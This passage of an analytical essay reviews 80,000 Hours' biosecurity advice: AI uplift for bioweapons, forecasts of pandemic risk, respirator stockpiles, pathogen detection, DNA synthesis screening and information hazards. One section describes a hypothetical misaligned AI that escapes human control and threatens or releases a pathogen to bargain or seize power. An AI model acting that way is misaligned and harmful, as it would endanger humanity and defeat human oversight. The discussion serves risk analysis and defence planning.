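Richard Moulange, who then worked on AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Wiblin in January 2026 that the field had concentrated too much on novices. Moulange thinks the virology test has badly weakened the tacit-knowledge objection, because its questions cover laboratory problems that normally take experience to solve, although it can't test physical skills such as handling a pipette. He also thinks AI gives the most help to PhD students, skilled individuals and moderately capable groups, because novices will usually fail even with help and the most capable groups may not need it.

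If AI doubled everyone's odds of success, people with a middling chance would gain the most in percentage points. A 50% chance would rise to about 67%, while a 1% chance would rise to about 2% and a 99% chance to about 99.5%. Who has a middling chance depends on the task. Wiblin suggested that only a state programme would be close enough to making mirror bacteria for AI to help much, while novices might gain most on the simplest attacks.

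Which group is most dangerous also depends on how many people are in each. In the example, if novices attempting attacks outnumbered skilled people by more than about seventeen to one, AI would add more successful attacks by novices than by skilled people. This is Lewis's point about numbers, and a reason to keep testing novices as models improve.

Moulange's evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's tests on biologists with PhD-level training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them little help, Claude Opus 4 gave them a meaningful amount, and with Claude Opus 4.5 they came close to a danger threshold Anthropic had set in advance. In a later Anthropic test, biologists averaged 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, though even the best plans were not fully workable. The trend is worrying, but the biologists only planned on paper, so the tests cannot show whether AI helps skilled people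 as much in the laboratory.

Kaelber, who uses AI in bioengineering, similarly thinks in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (2026) that AI already lets moderately skilled people change existing viruses in dangerous ways, but that it can't invent a wholly new virus or replace the supplies needed to make one. He points to one kind of protein design in which about one design in a thousand worked in 2022 and about half did by 2025, so a small team can now make progress that once took far more work. Kaelber expects specialised biological tools to matter more than chatbots, so he doubts that slowing the development of the leading LLMs would do much to prevent biological threats.

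### How likely is an AI-enabled pandemic?

Moulange put the chance of an AI-enabled viral pandemic in 2026 at 1% to 2% and expected it to rise significantly in the following years. He said this was consistent with a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the XPT. The median expert in that survey gave a 0.3% chance per year of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. That estimate rose to 1.5% if LLMs could match a top team of virologists on the virology test, which o3 had already done by scoring slightly higher than the best teams.

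The experts thought that AI of this kind would add about 1.2 percentage points to the annual risk. But some evidence suggests that people who know the field overestimate how much AI helps novices. Before Active Site's trial, experts and superforecasters predicted that 27% of the LLM group and 12% of the internet group would finish the core tasks. Both predictions were too high, and the predicted advantage for the LLM group did not appear. This is a good reason to treat the survey's estimates as rough, though one trial of novices can't show that they are wrong.

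Moulange's estimate also looks high compared with the longer-term forecasts. If the risk stayed at 1% to 2% a year from 2026 to the end of 2099, the chance of at least one AI-enabled pandemic would be about 52% to 78%. The XPT groups gave only a 4% to 10% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2100. Both could be right if most AI-enabled pandemics killed less than 1% of humanity, as COVID-19 did, or if the annual risk soon fell; otherwise, one of them is badly wrong. A year without an AI-enabled pandemic would provide almost no evidence about which is right, because even Moulange's estimate implies a 98% to 99% chance of that.

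### Suspicious requests to Claude

There is now some evidence about what real users ask for. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes five cases in which, according to Kaelber, users hid which country they were in while asking Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. Anthropic banned accounts and strengthened its safeguards, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*.

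The users were scientists, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, which fits Moulange's view that skilled people deserve more attention. But the same research can lead to vaccines or to weapons, so Anthropic could not tell whether their purpose was legitimate and erred on the side of caution. In a statement carried by WDBO, it also said that the cases in its report "aren't typical misuse", so these five cases are little evidence of how common such requests are. They also don't show whether Claude's help would have made a difference.

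### Pathogens as a tool of a misaligned AI

80,000 Hours also worries that an AI system could escape human control and use a pathogen itself. The AI could threaten to release the pathogen to bargain with humanity, or use it to weaken civilisation and seize power. 80,000 Hours argues that this would take fewer resources than, for example, launching a nuclear missile. It points to *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which an AI takeover involves biological weapons.

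The tacit-knowledge objection applies here too. An AI can't handle laboratory equipment without robots, automated laboratories or people willing to work for it, who might not know the purpose of their work. It would also have a reason not to kill most people while it still needed them to run power stations and make computer chips. In *AI 2027*, the AI attacks only after robots can do that work. These obstacles make an early attack less likely, but an AI could still benefit from threatening an attack it never wanted to carry out.

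According to Wiblin, some people who worry about misaligned AI think better biological defences would be pointless, because a very capable AI could so easily make so many different pathogens. Moulange disagrees. That view assumes an AI with almost no practical limits. A weaker AI, or one with only brief access to a laboratory, might fail against a well-prepared society.

80,000 Hours also suggests that one policy career could reduce the risks from both AI and biotechnology, because both fields involve weighing a new technology's benefits against its dangers and require similar skills. Lewis was more doubtful in 2020. He saw the similarities, but thought it would be surprising if work on biology did more for AI governance than work on AI governance itself, so he advised people torn between the fields to commit to one. That is still sensible advice for most policy careers, but it applies less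 to jobs such as testing AI models for biological dangers, which contribute directly to both fields.

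## What the profile tells people to work on

In his 2020 report for 80,000 Hours, Lewis named only three main centres working explicitly on GCBRs: the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. He expected jobs there to be rare and hard to get, though he hoped a mature field would have room for dozens of people. In the meantime, he suggested building a career in a nearby field and steering its money and attention towards the worst risks.

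Lewis thought that people who cared about the long-term future would contribute most by setting priorities. Another competent scientist could replace an altruistic vaccine researcher, but few people who allocate science budgets give extra weight to disasters that could end civilisation. The US government came first on his list of places to do this work, ahead of synthetic biology and international organisations. This advice suited discreet people with advanced degrees and, ideally, US citizenship.

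Lewis gives two examples of gaps that more effort could help close. One is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no way to verify that its members comply. Its members also decide by unanimity, so a single state was able to block agreement at a review conference. The other is dual-use research, which people could misuse. One scientist can often decide alone to run a risky experiment, so the most optimistic person may go ahead even if nearly everyone else in the field thinks it is too dangerous. Lewis calls this the unilateralist's curse. Outside review does not always help. The US National Institutes of Health funded influenza experiments that passed the usual checks, and concerns arose only after the results became known.

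The shorter profile still used both examples in April 2026. In the rewritten version, 80,000 Hours moved them to a list of "other ways to contribute" and put three projects first: detecting new pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment, and restricting access to dangerous information and materials. Two of the three are largely engineering and logistics problems. Lewis had mentioned engineers and entrepreneurs in 2020, but under "speculative possibilities".

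### Detecting a silent pathogen

Health authorities mostly notice a new disease when people fall ill and go to hospital or miss school. They would notice too late if a pathogen spread for years before causing serious symptoms. HIV spread for decades before anyone discovered it, and an airborne pathogen with a similar delay could infect most of the world before anyone noticed it.

Metagenomic sequencing avoids this problem because it does not depend on symptoms or on knowing what to look for. Laboratories collect wastewater or nasal swabs, read all the genetic material in them, and search for sequences that are becoming more common or show signs of engineering. SecureBio is building such a system, and the 2026 US federal budget includes money for a national one.

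In *The four pillars*, Snyder-Beattie sets a target of recognising any new pathogen at least a month before it would have infected most of the world. If infections double every three days, that means noticing it by the time about 0.1% of people have caught it, since nine more doublings (27 days) would infect about half the world. He thinks a concerted effort could achieve this by the end of 2027 for less than about $100 million a year.

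But 0.1% of the world's population is about eight million people, and detection at that point would come too late for many of them. It would help everyone else only if governments acted within days on a signal from a disease that had not yet made many people sick. The sequencing also needs a constant supply of samples from enough places, which is hard to pay for when nothing seems wrong.

### Why respirators come before vaccines

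Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, thinks the best defences against engineered pandemics will come from physics and engineering. A vaccine works against particular pathogens, and someone with the right tools may be able to design one that evades it, much as viruses evolve to escape immunity. A physical barrier is harder to evade, because a pathogen has to enter the body to infect anyone.

Vaccines can also be an expensive way to defend against an attacker. After the September 2001 attacks, the US spent more than $1 billion on enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population. Snyder-Beattie told Wiblin that this could be 1,000 to 10,000 times what an attack would cost to carry out.

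He prefers the elastomeric respirator, a reusable rubber-like mask with replaceable filters. 80,000 Hours says that these masks typically filter out 99% of incoming particles, cost less than $50, need new filters only every six months, and can last more than ten years in storage. If an infected person and a healthy person both wore one, about one particle in 10,000 would reach the healthy person. This assumes that the masks filter exhaled air as well as inhaled air, and that both people wear them properly.

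Researchers at the non-profit Blueprint Biosecurity estimated that stockpiling enough of these respirators for essential workers worldwide would cost about $50 billion over 20 years, or $2.5 billion a year. One analysis put the economic cost of COVID-19 at well over $10 trillion. The stockpile would pay for itself if it prevented 0.5% of a loss that large.

That sum assumes such a pandemic will happen while the stockpile exists. FAS's *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* extrapolates from history to put the chance at 4% to 11% or more over the next 20 years. At those odds, the stockpile would have to prevent about 5% to 13% of the loss. Snyder-Beattie cites a much higher estimate from the Center for Global Development, a think tank, of about a 50% chance within 25 years of a pandemic at least as bad as COVID-19. That is about 43% over 20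 years, which lowers the necessary share to about 1.2%.

Even 1.2% might be optimistic for a repeat of COVID-19. Power stations and food supplies mostly kept running in 2020, and much of the economic damage came from other people staying at home, which masks for essential workers would not have prevented. The stockpile makes more sense as insurance against a pandemic so deadly that essential workers refuse to go to work. The losses would then far exceed $10 trillion, and the masks might prevent a large part of them.

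The masks' price and lifespan also matter. The price of $50 seems about right for now, since the Center for Health Security's *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators* (2024) proposed that the US buy 200,000 for about $10 million. But Snyder-Beattie's plan to buy 30 million for the US for less than $500 million would require a price below $17. He told Wiblin that a $10 mask with a shelf life of 20 years would cost 50 cents per person per year. A footnote in *The four pillars* gives the typical recommended storage life as about five years, and a $50 mask replaced that often would cost $10 a year, twenty times as much. This is still cheap for a rich country, but the difference matters a lot to a philanthropist who wants to protect the whole world.

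The US government bought about 2.7 million elastomeric respirators in 2023 and 2024, but studies suggest that 12 to 45 million Americans would have to keep working outside their homes during a catastrophic pandemic to prevent infrastructure from collapsing.

People would also have to wear the masks for long periods. Snyder-Beattie concedes that the masks collect condensation, make it harder to talk, and are unpopular with healthcare workers. He expects people to put up with this if infection means certain death. That seems right, but many terrible pandemics would be much less deadly, and people might not bother to wear the masks in those.

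### The four-pillar plan

Respirators and detection are two of Snyder-Beattie's four "pillars" of defence. The third is "biohardening", or making buildings safe from pathogens, which is needed because people can't eat or sleep in a respirator. Staying away from other people would usually be enough to avoid a disease that spreads from person to person. But mirror bacteria could contaminate the air outside, so people would need filters, germ-killing ultraviolet light or disinfectant vapours to keep their homes safe.

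No government could install such equipment everywhere in a few weeks, so Snyder-Beattie wants to find out whether ordinary people could improvise it. He aims to produce instructions that would let them cut their exposure by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. In early tests, tape and towels cut exposure to the particles that are hardest to filter by a factor of about 30. He thinks spending $5 to $10 million a year could show by the end of 2027 whether the target is achievable.

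The fourth pillar is medicine developed after scientists identify the threat. Snyder-Beattie has a hunch that for any possible pathogen, some drug could stop it, because anything that copies itself needs complicated machinery that a simpler molecule could jam. But drugs take a long time to develop and produce, so the other pillars are meant to keep society running until a drug is available.

Snyder-Beattie estimates that the first three pillars could provide widespread protection by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion. Blueprint's figure is $50 billion, but his includes respirators only for the US, at the lower price, and leaves out 20 years of maintenance. He calls the plan a hypothesis, which is fair, because respirators and air filters work but nobody has shown that a frightened population could use them well enough to keep a country running.

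### Restricting access to dangerous information and materials

In addition to physical defences, which limit the damage from an attack, 80,000 Hours recommends restrictions on access that are meant to prevent one. These include screening orders for synthetic DNA, certifying benchtop machines that make DNA, training AI systems not to produce dangerous sequences, and limiting access to the most powerful biological AI models and the pathogen data used to train them.

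DNA synthesis screening has advanced furthest in law. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that will take full effect in October 2027. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesis machines from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), and report suspicious orders. New machines must block any job that an approved screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

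The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, so a supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening. A future president could also revise the policy. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, could fix some of these problems, and NTI wants Congress to combine them into a law that covers every supplier.

Esvelt welcomed the policy but worries about the minimum length for screening, as 王 reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), a Chinese account of a news story in *Science*. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins added that older benchtop machines remain in use and that people can modify pathogens without ordering synthetic DNA. She considers screening necessary but also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

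American rules could still influence other countries. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to the American market.

Sentinel Bio, a non-profit, wants more than 80% of DNA suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), who work there, explain in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that many current screening systems may need upgrades because of new laboratory techniques and more capable AI agents. They remain optimistic, but would give screening a lower priority if it stopped working well enough.

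Restrictions on AI models and pathogen data depend more on voluntary decisions. OpenAI sets its own danger thresholds, and the Stanford team that designed new viruses chose for itself which data to leave out. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk of their models helping with biological weapons, but it sets no standard for their safeguards. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats general AI models, biological data and biological AI tools as separate problems for regulators. This makes sense because a rule for companies that run chatbots would do little about a specialised model that anyone can download.

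### Who the field needs

80,000 Hours changed its career advice along with its list of projects. In its older career review, *Biorisk research, strategy, and policy*, it divided the field into policy and technical work and asked readers whether they were deeply concerned about extinction, could be discreet, and had a chance of getting a PhD from a top-30 school. The 2026 replacement, Gertler and Lewis's *Pandemic prevention and biosecurity*, adds a third path for entrepreneurs and operations staff. It keeps the PhD question only as a useful sign for scientists and drops the discretion question from its advice on fit.

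Technical work includes designing better respirators and writing software that finds outbreaks in sequencing data. People in policy might persuade a government to pay for a stockpile or restrict dangerous experiments. Entrepreneurs and operations staff would then get the respirators made and delivered, or negotiate with each city that hosts a detection system.

Gertler and Lewis think biosecurity has a greater shortage of these builders than AI safety does. AI safety work consists mostly of research, programming, writing and advocacy, whereas several of the best biosecurity projects require factories, supply chains and the money to pay for them. Healthcare is also slow and heavily regulated, so someone who can shorten a six-month wait by several weeks is especially valuable. They add that biosecurity already has ideas they are "confident can work". That confidence is fair for respirators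 but premature for improvised clean rooms, which still need basic testing.

They suggest four ways to test whether the work suits you:

- ask people in biosecurity what they do all day
- take a course, such as the one run by the non-profit BlueDot Impact
- study independently from a reading list
- join a fellowship, which is especially useful for getting into policy

The field is small enough for one person to matter. A member of Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team counted about 160 people worldwide who work full time on reducing existential biological risk. The count excludes people for whom biosecurity is only part of the job and people whose work helps only indirectly. It includes everyone at organisations that focus squarely on the problem, even those who care more about smaller pandemics. Snyder-Beattie put the number below 100 in August 2025, but the two figures may be based on different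 definitions, so they are weak evidence of growth.

A broader definition would give a much larger number, since thousands of people work on pandemics in general and some of their work would help in the worst cases. The evidence of neglect is stronger for particular projects. For example, as far as Monrad and colleagues can tell, nobody works full time on securing benchtop DNA machines.

### Choosing between AI and biosecurity

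80,000 Hours ranks AI above pandemics, but personal fit can outweigh the ranking. A virologist deciding between the two fields, for example, might do more good by working on pandemics.

| | AI safety | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the risk | 10 | 1 |
| Share of the risk that a typical extra worker removes | 1 | 4 |
| Her productivity compared with a typical worker | 1 | 4 |
| Value of her work (the three multiplied together) | 10 | 16 |

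In this example, the virologist should choose biosecurity, even though the AI risk is ten times as large. A typical worker should choose AI, which comes out ahead by 10 to 4. The virologist's training reverses that choice if it makes her more than 2.5 times as productive in biosecurity as in AI safety.

The second row matters just as much, and people disagree about it. If an extra worker removed the same share of the risk in either field, the virologist would have to be more than ten times as productive in biosecurity as in AI safety. 80,000 Hours considers AI safety the more neglected field, which would raise that number. Ajeya takes the opposite view in *Ajeya's quick takes*, a series of EA Forum posts. She puts existential risk at about 20% to 30% from AI and 1% to 3% from biology, but thinks biosecurity is so much more neglected that a number of generalists should probably switch to it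 from AI. If she is right, some people should choose biosecurity even without a biology background.

### Information hazards

People who enter the field also have to be careful about what they research and publish. An information hazard is true information whose spread could help someone cause harm. Lewis applies the term to general principles as well as detailed instructions, because people who have tried to use disease as a weapon have often been surprisingly incompetent, and he doesn't want to help them become more capable.

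Warnings about biological weapons can themselves prompt people to seek them. Ayman al-Zawahiri, who led al-Qaeda's unsuccessful attempt to make a biological weapon, wrote that the group noticed such weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Lewis also says that Western concern about biological weapons between the world wars arguably inspired the founder of Japan's programme. Lewis does not conclude that these warnings were mistakes, since the treaty that came out of that concern may have prevented more harm than it caused.

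Lewis warns newcomers against some original research, such as working out the most dangerous changes someone could make to a pathogen. He thinks this is plausibly better not done at all, and certainly not in public. A newcomer may not recognise a dangerous result, and nobody can take it back after publication. He recommends leaving decisions about such research to the consensus of people in the field, which also guards against the unilateralist's curse. Work on detecting outbreaks, tracing their source or speeding up treatments is usually safer because it mainly helps defenders.

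Caution also has drawbacks. People looking for unknown risks discovered that mirror life could be very dangerous, which 80,000 Hours calls one of the biggest recent successes in biosecurity. Some people who used to urge strict caution now think they overdid it, partly because others may soon be able to get the most worrying information from freely available AI models anyway. They still discourage people from brainstorming new ways to cause a pandemic.
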